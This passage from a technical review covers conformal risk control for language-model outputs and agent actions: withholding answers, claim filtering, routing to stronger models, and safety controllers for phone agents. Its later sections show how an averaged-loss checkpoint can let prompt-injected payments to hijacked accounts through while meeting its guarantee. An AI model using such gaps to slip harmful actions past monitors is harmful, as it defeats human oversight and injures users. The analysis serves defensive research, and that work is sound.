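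The harmful share among executed actions is harder to control because, like the error rate among given answers, it is not monotone. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies the equivalent problem in question answering. It gives an exact example, with independent cases, in which a published rule picks the highest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration data and misses its target. The rule uses the same loss as Lin and Dong. If the expected loss exceeds zero by a small β and the system answers a share r of the questions, the error rate among its answers can exceed α by β/r. For a system that answers one question in ten, an expected loss 0.1 percentage points above zero can put the error rate a full percentage point above α.

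Wang and colleagues start their own search from a strict threshold, the anchor. Separate data must first show that the expected loss there is at most −η, so that there is a reserve η to spend. The rule may then raise the threshold past up to h further calibration scores. The new case falls in that extra stretch with probability at most h/(n + 1), and there it can add at most 1 − α to the loss. The reserve covers this cost if

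$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q),$$

where q bounds the chance that the anchor looks unacceptable on the calibration data.

Suppose the target error rate is 5%, and the anchor answers 40% of questions and gets 2% of those wrong. The reserve is 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.012. With 999 calibration cases, h can be at most 10, and with 9,999 it can be at most 126. However much data the user collects, the rule can answer at most about 1.3% of all questions beyond the 40% that the anchor already answers. In tests on three question-answering datasets, the method answered more questions than the anchor alone, but it was very cautious where the reserve was small. Its guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets.

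*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) handles systems that return sets of answers. It uses one threshold to decide which inputs the system accepts and another to set how many answers it returns for them. Yu and Liu give a simultaneous high-probability certificate for both the risk among accepted outputs and the share of outputs accepted. The share accepted matters because a system can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing.

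Some withholding is unavoidable however good the score is. If 24 of 100 outputs are wrong and the user wants at most 10% of the released ones to be wrong, a perfect detector still has to withhold 15.6%, because (24 − 15.6)/(100 − 15.6) is about 10%. For a loss with maximum M and an average of μ before any filtering, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that the minimum share withheld is

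$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

In a task of finding names in text, this minimum was 15.6% with a 72-billion-parameter language model and 35.6% with a 3-billion-parameter one. With a joint budget of 10%, a perfect detector would have to withhold 14 of the 100 outputs in the example, which is only slightly fewer. The two targets differ much more when the detector is poor, because the system then withholds many good outputs along with the bad ones.

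### Rare but very large losses

An average loss of 1% can mean that every payment loses 1% of the maximum, or that one payment in a hundred loses all of it. By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing at least half the maximum is at most 2%. That limit isn't enough for a company that couldn't survive a single total loss.

The company can instead limit how often large losses occur, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of payments lose over $10,000. It then gives a case a loss of 1 if the payment loses more than $10,000 and 0 otherwise. This loss is still monotone, so the methods above apply unchanged, but they now control a quantile. If the true risk is at most 1%, the 99th percentile of the dollar losses is at most $10,000. But a loss of $11,000 counts the same as a loss of $10 million.

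Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. A bound on the ordinary average gives little control over it. If losses range from 0 to 1, a system can meet a 1% bound on average loss even when every case in the worst 1% has the maximum loss of 1.

Jake Snell and others proposed a general method, quantile risk control, in 2022. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as using the sorted calibration losses to draw a curve that lies above all the true quantiles at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Averaging the upper part of the curve gives a bound on CVaR.

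One version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the user bounds the 90th percentile by reading off the loss at about the 94.3rd percentile of the calibration data. Above about the 95.7th percentile, the adjusted percentile exceeds 100, and the method has to assume the worst possible loss. This version needs more than 18,000 cases to give an informative bound on the 99th percentile, whereas a bound on that percentile alone needs 299. A second version, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter at the extremes.

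Chen and colleagues replace the curve with a direct estimate of the chosen tail measure plus a margin for sampling error. They tested all three approaches on toxic language, using 10,000 prompts and 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, an older open model. The system used an automatic score to select which responses it could release, and the loss for a prompt was the human toxicity rating of the worst response released. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. All three approaches kept CVaR within the target for the worst half, quarter and tenth of prompts. The direct estimate was the least cautious, so the system had to generate fewer responses before it found one it could release.

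The "human" ratings in this test came from a toxicity classifier, and the automatic scores came from a deliberately biased version of it. The proof for the direct estimate applies only as the number of prompts grows toward infinity, while the two curve-based bounds hold for any number of prompts. The worst tenth of 6,000 calibration prompts is 600 prompts, but a company worried about a disaster that happens in one case out of a thousand would have about six relevant cases in that sample.

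A follow-up paper, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the threshold as new outcomes arrive. It makes no assumption about how the data arise, but it controls the CVaR of the whole observed sequence, and only in the long run, so large losses can still occur early on.

### Why no method can cover every single input

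A user might want the 1% bound to hold for each payment separately, so that, given this account number in this email, the chance that the payment is harmful and gets through is at most 1%. No useful method can promise that without assumptions about the data. Rina Foygel Barber and others published results on this limit in 2021, and her textbook with Angelopoulos and Bates gives a short proof for prediction sets. The same argument works for a checkpoint.

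Suppose a calibration procedure meets the 1% bound for every input, whatever the distribution of the data. For any payment x, there is a distribution almost identical to the real one, except that with a tiny probability ε a case is exactly x and is a violation. Inputs are so varied that x would otherwise never recur exactly, so under this distribution x is always a violation, and the procedure has to block it with a probability of at least 99%.

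But with a probability of at least 1 − nε, n calibration cases from the imagined world include no copy of x, so the procedure has no way to distinguish them from real-world cases. Because ε can be as small as we like, the procedure must also block x with a probability of at least 99% in the real world. Since x could be any payment, the procedure blocks at least 99% of all payments, including harmless ones.

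When the prediction is a number, the corresponding result is that the interval must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every distribution in which no single input has positive probability, including simple and well-behaved ones. A method can't give wide intervals for difficult distributions and useful ones for the rest, because it has no way to distinguish the two kinds.

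### Groups behind a correct average

If the company divides its cases into groups in advance and calibrates each group separately, the ordinary guarantee holds within every group, though each group then needs its own calibration cases. Without separate calibration, an overall budget of α only limits the risk in a group that makes up a share π of all cases to α/π. With a budget of 1%, the risk can reach 5% in a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, and a group that makes up 1% of them can fail every time.

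An audit of heart-attack screening shows how large the differences can be. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Conformal prediction returned "yes", "no", or both when the case was unclear, with a target of including the true answer 90% of the time. It met the target overall, but the groups fared very differently:

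| Group | Share of sets with the true answer |
|---|---|
| Women | 94% |
| Men | 86% |
| Ages 18–39 | 99% |
| Ages 60 and over | 82% |

The oldest group, which had the highest risk of heart disease, got the weakest protection. This held for three kinds of model. The choice of denominator made this worse, because 59% of the group got the answer "both", which can't be wrong. The group's single answers were wrong 44% of the time.

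Calibrating separately by sex and age brought every group to 90%. But it also raised the share of people over 60 who got "both" to 71%, and gave 9.5% of the youngest group an empty set.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found similar gaps in forecasts for Alzheimer's disease. In 57 of the 68 combinations of patient cohort, attribute, forecasting model and target they examined, a standard method fell short for the high-risk group. A single calibration for everyone failed when a group had unusually large forecasting errors, and more data couldn't fix that. Separate calibration failed when a group had too few patients. The strictly valid interval would then have been infinite, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed error as the cut-off. With n patients in the group, this covers a new patient with probability n/(n + 1), or only 90% of the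 time when n is 9.

Language models show the same problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested a single confidence threshold for all multiple-choice questions, with a 10% limit on errors among the answers given. When the mix of question groups differed between the calibration and test data, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Averaging is only part of the cause, because the changed mix also breaks exchangeability.

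The rule is also weaker than it looks because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. Salem and colleagues call it conformal risk control, but it tries 100 thresholds and picks the highest one that passes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate among answered questions. This search needs a correction because the error rate can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

They then calibrated separate thresholds for groups of questions. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the two most accurate models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two, Qwen3-4B, withheld every answer.

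## What has it been used to control, and how often can the target be met?

Researchers have used conformal risk control and similar methods to build sets of answers, delete doubtful claims, withhold whole answers, pass questions to a stronger model and stop agents from taking risky steps. In most of their tests, the average loss was near or below the budget. To achieve this, the system withholds, deletes or hands off some of the output, and it must do so for a large share when the language model is often wrong. In a 2026 study of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the most successful method could certify only 80.

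### Sets of answers

The earliest language example is the question-answering test in the 2022 preprint by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each factual question, a retrieval system found 100 Wikipedia passages, and a second model picked out several hundred candidate answers and rated each one. The system then returned every candidate whose rating reached a cut-off. Returning more answers was the cautious choice because a longer list can only lower the loss.

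The loss was 1 minus the F1 score of the best answer on the list. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the returned answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the returned one. One reference answer to "Where was Barack Obama born?" is "Honolulu, Hawaii". If the best answer on the list is "Honolulu", all of its words are in the reference answer but it contains only half of the reference answer's words, so F1 is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3.

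The budget was 0.30, because an F1 of about 0.7 was the lowest score at which an answer was usually nearly correct. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across splits. With an average loss of 0.30, some lists may still contain no nearly correct answer. There is also no fallback, so a user who receives a long list has to choose an answer from it.

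A model that writes free text has no ready-made list of candidate responses, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set by sampling responses one at a time. The method calibrates a stopping rule, which ends the sampling once the set is likely enough to contain at least one acceptable response, and a rejection rule, which discards poor samples. It can also pick out phrases or sentences within the set that are each correct, again with a guarantee. The method chooses its settings with Learn then Test rather than conformal risk control, so its guarantees hold for most calibration sets instead of on average over all of them.

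### Removing doubtful claims

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to the individual claims in a long answer. Their method splits a response into claims, scores each one and deletes those that look too doubtful. The loss is 1 if the remaining text contains any false claim and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee limits the share of responses that still contain a false claim. With this 0-or-1 loss, conformal risk control and ordinary conformal prediction are equivalent. If every claim looks too doubtful, the method deletes the whole response, which then counts as correct. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès extended the approach the same year by adapting the calibration to the prompt, which protects hard prompts better than a guarantee averaged over all prompts.

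Deleting doubtful claims works well for a list of independent facts, but in a mathematical solution, where each step depends on earlier ones, removing a doubtful step can leave the rest useless. Asking a language model to fill the gaps may introduce new false claims. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) instead leave responses intact and calibrate which ones the system may give.

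Another language model rates its confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier claims are right. The confidence in the whole response is the product of these ratings, so a response with ten claims rated 0.95 each gets about 0.60. The system samples 20 responses to a prompt, discards those below a calibrated cut-off and picks one of the others at random. It also adds a refusal to the pool, with a fixed starting weight of 10%, so that it always has a safe response to return.

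The remaining 90% of the weight is split evenly, which gives each of the 20 sampled responses 4.5%. If all 20 pass the cut-off, the system refuses 10% of the time. If only two pass, it refuses with probability 10/(10 + 9), or about 53%. If one of those two is wrong, the chance of giving a wrong response is 4.5/19, or 24%. If a slightly stricter cut-off then removes only the correct one, that chance rises to 4.5/14.5, or 31%. A stricter cut-off can therefore increase the loss, so the loss is not monotone. Emmenegger and colleagues monotonize the loss for each prompt, which made the rule only slightly more cautious in their tests.

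With the repaired loss, the ordinary expected-loss guarantee holds when the system chooses from a finite pool of samples in this way. For other ways of sampling from the same model, the proof holds only as the number of samples per prompt goes to infinity.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 682 people and on 500 mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses. They compared the method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, and both met the targets. On the mathematics problems, the filter often left incomplete solutions once the target required at least 60% of responses to be free of errors. The new method degraded less, and when it answered, its solutions became more complete as the target rose.

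The results were less clear for biographies. The language model that graded the output rated a heavily edited biography above a refusal, so the new method had a lower average score when refusals were counted. When the new method did not refuse, its biographies were slightly more likely to contain an error. Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned the truth labels, using the person's Wikipedia article as a reference. The guarantee therefore limits errors as GPT-5.4 labels them, and some of those labels may be wrong.

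### Withholding whole answers

A simpler approach scores the whole answer and withholds it if the score is too high. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and others used conformal risk control this way to limit how often a model gives made-up answers. They limited the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. This loss is monotone, so the ordinary guarantee applies.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loss but lets the system abstain, generate a new answer or pass the question on. One of its scores is based on agreement among several responses to the same question. The method converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how closely that vector aligns with the others. This needs several responses per question but no access to the model's internals.

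They also group the labelled cases into batches and calibrate on randomly weighted batch averages. In a test on ambiguous questions, this brought the measured risk closer to the budget and made the threshold vary less between calibrations. But batching raises the correction for the unseen case to 1/(number of batches + 1). A company that puts 1,000 labelled answers into 50 batches can't certify a budget below 1/51, or about 2%, whereas the ordinary rule could certify a budget of 0.1%.

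Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, need only one response per problem. They studied models solving mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They first trained the models to produce as many correct answers as possible within the limit, then froze them and calibrated which answers to submit. Their score averages the "surprise" of the 10% of tokens in the written answer to which the model gave the lowest probability, where a less probable token has higher surprise. This keeps a long answer from looking suspect just because it is long, and limits the influence of a single odd word.

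For Omni-MATH, the harder of two problem collections, the calibration set had 300 problems and the budget was 6.5%, so the rule let at most 18 wrong calibration answers through. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on new problems. The first two result columns are shares of all problems, before and after calibration. The last is the share of submitted answers that were still wrong.

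| Problems and token limit | Correct answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Wrong share of submissions after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 41.4% → 33.9% | 18.9% → 7.1% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8K | 57.5% → 39.1% | 26.4% → 5.9% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 29.3% → 16.7% | 30.3% → 5.8% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 38.8% → 18.0% | 41.8% → 6.5% | 27% |

Most of the wrong answers were removed, but so were about half of the correct ones on Omni-MATH. More than a quarter of the remaining submissions were wrong, even though wrong submissions as a share of all problems stayed within the budget. Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among submitted answers, using Learn then Test. On Omni-MATH this succeeded in only 3 of 72 attempts, all with a loose limit of 30%. With a 10% limit, ten candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, the test needs at least 44 submitted calibration answers,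 even if all of them are correct.

The first row of the table is slightly over budget, which the guarantee allows because it applies to the average over calibration sets. The measured rate met its target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, token limit and budget. When Chen and Li re-split the problems in 2,000 different ways for the 8-billion-parameter model at the 4K limit, wrong submissions averaged 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH.

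They also compared calibration with penalising wrong answers during training. On DAPO at the 4K limit, the penalised model submitted wrong answers to 10.2% of problems and correct answers to 29.4%. The calibrated model submitted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. The penalised model ran out of tokens on 58% of problems, compared with 36% for the model trained without a penalty. Running out of tokens was one way to avoid the penalty, but a model that rarely finishes has few correct answers to learn from.

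### Passing questions to a stronger model

A system can refer a doubtful question to a stronger, more expensive model instead of withholding the answer. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates when to do this for multiple-choice questions. A cheaper model rates every option, and the system keeps those rated within a margin λ of the highest. If only one option remains, the system returns it. Otherwise, the stronger model chooses among the remaining options. A wider margin is more cautious because it keeps more options and sends more questions to the stronger model.

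Overman and Bayati tested GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap model and GPT-4.1 as the stronger one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The loss was 1 if the stronger model would have answered correctly but the correct option was no longer available. The stronger model's own mistakes counted as zero loss. The budget therefore limits how much accuracy the system can lose relative to always using the stronger model, but does not control the total error rate. They used 400 questions for calibration and 284 for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

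| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| Budget 25% | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| Budget 15% | 71.4% | $0.30 | 45% |
| Budget 10% | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| Budget 5% | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Stronger model only | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

With a budget of 10%, accuracy could have dropped to 73.3%, but it stayed at 76.6%. Some of the difference probably comes from questions that the cheap model answers correctly and the stronger one gets wrong. Even so, 23.4% of the system's answers were wrong, more than twice the 10% budget.

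A company could spend the same money sending randomly chosen questions to the stronger model. The calibrated system was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than random routing at the 10% budget, but 1.1 points less accurate at the 25% budget. Calibration makes the loss of accuracy predictable, but the savings depend on how well the cheap model's ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

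In a second test, Overman and Bayati examined the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety on 3,552 prompts, each with two responses, the more helpful of which was less safe. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness, and a fixed rule chose the safer response whenever the system used it. The average safety loss stayed within all six budgets, from 0.1 to 0.6. But the rule relied on human labels of how severe each violation was, so the test assumes a perfect safety judge.

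### Checking each step of a phone agent

*CORA* uses the threshold to decide which of an agent's actions a phone carries out. The agent proposes one action at a time, such as a tap, a swipe or typed text. A model called the Guardian scores the action based on the user's goal and the screen, and the phone carries it out if the score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort.

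Write $\ell$ for a label that is 1 if the proposed step is harmful and 0 if it is not, and s for the Guardian's score. The loss at threshold τ is

$$L(\tau) = \ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s \le \tau\},$$

which equals 1 only if the step is harmful and the phone carries it out. The loss is monotone, and *CORA* uses the standard calculation for the threshold. Its average is a joint rate, the share of all proposed steps that are harmful and executed. Yet the text explains a budget of 1% as a limit on the harmful share of the actions that the agent carries out on its own, which is a larger number whenever the Guardian stops anything.

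The main test used 150 risky tasks in 29 phone apps. In a third of them the user asked for something harmful, in another third malicious text appeared on the screen, and in the rest the agent could easily make a mistake, such as an unwanted purchase. The harm rate was 4.37% across all steps and 5.34% across executed steps. Only the first rate would meet the 5% budget that *CORA* uses in its tests of individual components. People wrote these tasks separately from the calibration data, so the two sets were not exchangeable and the formal guarantee did not cover the test.

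The over-intervention rate was 19.23%. *CORA* counts every step sent to the Diagnostician in this rate, including harmful steps that the Guardian was right to stop, so it is not a false-alarm rate. On 150 similar tasks with no harmful steps, where every intervention is a false alarm, the rate was only 0.42%. When *CORA* combines the two sets with equal weight, the harm rate falls to 2.19%, half the original figure, only because the second set has no harmful steps.

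These results make it hard to tell how much harm the controller prevents. AutoGLM, an agent that *CORA* wraps in another of its tests, had a harm rate of 3.58% without any controller, lower than *CORA*'s own. But it also executed a smaller share of its steps, 44% compared with *CORA*'s 80%, which gave it fewer chances to do harm. The published figures are also inconsistent. By the stated definitions, AutoGLM's harm rate divided by its executed share should equal the harmful share of its executed steps, but the division gives 8.1% and the table lists 6.42%.

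The component tests suggest that the fallback can push harm above the budget. On 1,075 held-out steps with a budget of 5%, the calibrated threshold gave a harm rate of 2.42% and let the phone execute 90% of steps. In the test that compared the Diagnostician with a set of simple rules, the same threshold gave a harm rate of 5.67%, with 93% of steps executed, probably because the Diagnostician allowed some steps that the Guardian had rejected. The calibrated loss counts every rejected step as harmless, so it leaves out any harm from rejected steps that a fallback allows.

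### The least a system has to withhold

If the base risk μ, the average loss over all outputs, is above α, a system must withhold some outputs to keep the average loss of those it releases at or below α. A short calculation gives the minimum share it must withhold.

Let p be the share of outputs that the system releases, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. The released outputs have an average loss of at most α, so they contribute at most αp to the base risk. The withheld ones have a loss of at most 1 each, so they contribute at most 1 − p. Together,

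$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

No threshold, score or amount of calibration data can avoid this limit. The 15.6% that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives for finding names with a 72-billion-parameter model comes from it, with μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10.

A system reaches this minimum only if every output it withholds has the maximum loss of 1. In name-finding, many outputs are partly right. If the withheld outputs had an average loss of 0.5, the system would have to withhold 35% of its outputs (0.14/0.40) to reach the same target.

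The score also has to be related to how bad the outputs are. If it isn't, the released outputs have an average loss of 0.24 at every threshold, and the only way to meet the target is to release nothing. The six scores in the study varied in how often they ranked a worse output as more suspect than a better one (0.5 is guessing). For the score based on agreement among ten sampled answers, this figure was about 0.8 on factual questions but only 0.60 on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Scores based on token probabilities were close to guessing on name-finding, at 0.51 to 0.54.

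The next table shows the minimum share a system would have to withhold to meet a 10% target. The base risk is averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task and dataset | Base risk | Minimum withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Names, CoNLL | 0.356 | 28.4% |
| Names, WNUT | 0.480 | 42.2% |
| Names, Few-NERD | 0.540 | 48.9% |
| Factual questions, TriviaQA | 0.441 | 37.9% |
| Factual questions, NQ Open | 0.804 | 78.2% |
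| Multiple choice, humanities | 0.333 | 25.9% |
| Multiple choice, science and mathematics | 0.516 | 46.2% |
| Extracting data into JSON fields | 0.033 | 0% |

These models are small, and some date from 2024, so stronger current models should have a lower base risk on the same tasks. Using a better model is the most direct way to lower the minimum. In the study's Qwen2.5 family, base risk averaged 49% with 3 billion parameters, 43% with 7 billion and 36% with 14 billion. A user could not have detected the problem from the models' own confidence, which averaged between 74% and 97% while the actual risk ranged from 3% to 80%.

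### How many of 716 combinations passed

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* then examines how often a method can certify a target in practice. It covers 716 combinations of six models, the eight datasets above, four targets of 20% or less and up to six scores. Each combination uses 60% of the data for calibration and the rest for testing.

The study calls its method conformal risk control, but the guarantee is a high-probability one and covers only released outputs. With 90% confidence over calibration sets, their average loss is at most α. The search starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it as long as an upper bound on this loss stays within α. If the strictest threshold fails, there is no certificate. The study tried three ways of computing the bound.

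Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin that depends only on the number of released calibration outputs, m:

$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where δ is 0.1 for 90% confidence. With 1,000 released outputs the margin is 3.9 percentage points. With fewer than 150 it is more than 10 points, so a 10% target is out of reach even if none of those outputs contains an error.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the losses. If 3% of 1,000 released answers are wrong, its margin is only about 2 percentage points. If all released outputs are perfect, 71 are enough to certify a 10% target. But its extra term for small samples can make it looser than Hoeffding's bound when losses vary a lot.

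The third method works like a series of bets that the true loss is below the target, α. A gambler starts with one unit of money, wins a little on each case whose loss is below α, and gives some back on each case whose loss is above it. If the true loss is α or more, the odds are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 10%. Reaching 10 units therefore certifies the threshold with 90% confidence.

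| Method | All 716 combinations | 88 with low variance | 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the main test split, and over five splits the betting method had one violation in 409 certificates. When only 10% of the data was used for calibration, the betting method also certified the most combinations, 4.2% compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding's bound.

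However, a better bound helped little on the hard tasks, as no method certified more than 1.3% of the combinations with high variance. Merging several scores into one did not help either, because every combination that passed with a merged score also passed with a single score.

Loosening the target helped more. With a target of 40%, the best bound for each task certified 28% of combinations for name-finding, 13% for factual questions and 19% for multiple choice. The simple Hoeffding bound produced the most certificates overall at this target, 57 out of 179, compared with 55 for betting and 48 for Bernstein. A 40% error rate is too high for most automatic decisions, but the filter could still sort outputs for human review.

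The methods could easily certify only one task, JSON extraction, in which a model reads a text and fills in named fields, much as an agent fills in the arguments of a tool call. With a base risk of 3.3%, the system met the targets without withholding anything. The JSON extraction dataset was also the only one with a low average variance, so it probably supplied most of the certificates in the table.

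Its loss is 1 minus an F1 score over all the fields in a record, so if the model gets one of ten fields wrong, the loss is only 0.1. An average loss of 3.3% could then mean that one record in three contains an error. A wrong account number in a financial filing, one of the errors that the study's introduction warns about, adds the same loss as a mistake in a minor detail.

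## Why can a bound on a whole action leave one argument unprotected?

A bound on a whole action limits the average loss over its arguments, and most arguments in a tool call can do little harm. If an attacker changes only the account number in a payment, the amount, date, reference and message text are still correct, so the average loss stays low. The company with 1,000 logged tool calls could meet a 1% budget while 40% of its payments went to the wrong account. Averaging a rare argument with many harmless ones lowers its apparent failure rate. This effect, called dilution, is the main subject of the paper by Rahman and colleagues.

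### Which arguments do the damage

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence who receives it. A rule for the whole tool call can't express this difference.

The roles they distinguish are targets, credentials, content, commands, selectors that pick out an object, and controls that change how a tool behaves. Only targets, commands and credentials carry authority.

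An attacker who wants money will change the account and has no reason to change the date. Violations are therefore likely to cluster in the few arguments that carry authority, which is when an average over all arguments is least informative.

### How high one role's rate can go

Let p be a role's prevalence, the share of all arguments that have the role. Let V be the role's own violation rate, the share of its arguments that are violations and get through. Let W be the same rate among all other arguments. The average rate over all arguments is then

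$$\bar V = pV + (1-p)W \ge pV .$$

If the average is at most α, dividing by p gives

$$V \le \frac{\bar V}{p} \le \frac{\alpha}{p} .$$

An average budget limits the risk in a group of patients or customers in the same way. But a role is part of a single case, so a company can overlook it even after checking that every kind of customer gets the same protection.

Nobody can improve on this limit without further information. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *SAGE-CP*, prove the equivalent limit for prediction sets and construct cases that reach it. In the worst case for a checkpoint, every violation falls on the one role. If p is no larger than α, every argument with that role can fail while the average stays within the budget.

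How close a real system comes to the limit depends on where the violations fall. If h is the share of all let-through violations that fall on the role, then

$$V = \frac{h\,\bar V}{p} .$$

The role's violation rate equals the average only when its share of violations, h, equals its share of arguments, p. If attackers only want money, all violations involve accounts, so h is 1 for that role and its rate is as high as the average allows.

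The company's log has 1,000 calls with eight arguments each, so an average of 1% allows 80 violations among the 8,000 arguments. Only the 200 payment calls have an account, so p is 1/40 and the 80 violations could affect 40% of accounts. If every call had an account, p would be 1/8 and the same 80 violations could affect 8% of accounts.

Calibration lowers the limit only slightly. If the company treats each call as a case and averages the loss over its arguments, the correction for the unseen case reduces the limit from 80 hijacked accounts to 72, which is still 36% of the accounts.

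If the average loss in the log is below the limit even with every argument allowed, the checkpoint blocks nothing. Suppose attackers changed 50 of the 200 accounts and nothing else. The average loss with every argument allowed is about 0.6%, which is below the 1% limit, so the rule lets all 50 hijacked payments through. The guarantee holds even though a quarter of the payments go to attackers.

### Dilution inside a call and across calls

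Two effects raise the possible rate of hijacked accounts from 1% to 40%. First, a payment has eight arguments, so a hijacked account adds only 1/8 to the average loss of its call. This raises the possible rate to 8%. Second, only one call in five in the log is a payment, and the other four have no account to hijack. This multiplies the possible rate by five, to 40%.

Fixing one effect can leave the other in place. If the company gave a loss of 1 to any call with a violation, the factor of eight would disappear, but the average would still include harmless calendar entries, so 5% of accounts could fail while the average loss stayed within 1%. If it instead calibrated payments separately but still averaged over their arguments, the factor of five would disappear, but 8% of accounts could fail.

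The JSON extraction task in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* shows dilution inside a single output. The average loss was 3.3% and no record had a loss above 33%, so at least one record in ten contained an error. The average doesn't show whether those errors were in account numbers or in minor details.

*CORA*, the safety controller for phones, gives each step a loss of either 0 or 1, so it avoids averaging over the parts of a step. But a single budget covers all taps, swipes and typed text, so a tap on "Confirm Transfer" counts as much as a swipe through a photo album. If payments, permission grants and messages made up one step in twenty, a 5% budget would allow every one of them to be harmful. Adding harmless tasks halved the controller's measured harm rate through the same kind of dilution.

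### Pooling arguments or averaging each call first

The company can average over a log in two ways. It can pool all 8,000 arguments and calculate the share that are violated, or it can calculate that share for each call and average the results over the 1,000 calls. The two averages agree when all calls have the same number of arguments, but they can differ a lot when payment calls have fewer or more arguments than other calls.

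In each row of the next table, the log has 200 payments, 800 other calls and 8,000 arguments in total. The last two columns give the most accounts that attackers could hijack without pushing the average loss above 1%.

| Arguments per payment | Arguments per other call | Pooled over arguments | Averaged per call first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| 4 | 9 | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
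| 12 | 7 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |

Suppose payments make up a share c of the calls and each has one account argument. If the loss is averaged over all arguments pooled together, the share of payments with a hijacked account can reach α/c times the average number of arguments per call. If the loss is averaged per call, that share can reach α/c times the number of arguments in a payment. Pooling therefore allows a change to an unrelated tool to weaken the protection of payments. For example, if a developer added ten optional fields to every non-payment call in the first row, the log would have 16,000 arguments, and the pooled average would allow 160 hijacked accounts instead of 80. The per-call average would still allow 80.

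Averaging per call also fits the guarantee's assumptions better, because whole calls are closer to exchangeable than individual arguments are. A single injected instruction can change several arguments in the same call, so they may fail together, and 8,000 arguments from 1,000 calls carry less information than 8,000 separate cases would. However, calls from the same episode can also be related.

The α/p formula above applies to pooled arguments, and to the per-call average when all calls have equal length. When lengths vary, the user has to replace p with the role's average share of a call, and arguments in short calls then count more toward the violation rate.

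### What a controller that sees only averages has to do

A company could respond to the bound by lowering its budget to αp, since an average of at most αp keeps the role's own rate at or below α. Rahman and colleagues prove that a controller needs at least this large a reduction if it receives only one score and one average loss per call.

A controller that bounds only the average loss on whole calls cannot distinguish between the following two situations. Suppose every call has eight arguments, one account and seven pieces of content, and an attacker tampers with exactly one argument in 8% of calls. In the first situation the attacker always changes the account, and in the second the attacker always changes a piece of content. The scores have the same distribution in both situations, and the average loss of a bad call that gets through is 1/8 in both, so the calibration data are statistically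 identical.

The controller must therefore use the same rule in both situations. Let b be the share of calls that are bad, q the share of bad calls that the rule lets through, and K the number of arguments per call. The average violation rate is

$$\bar V = \frac{bq}{K} .$$

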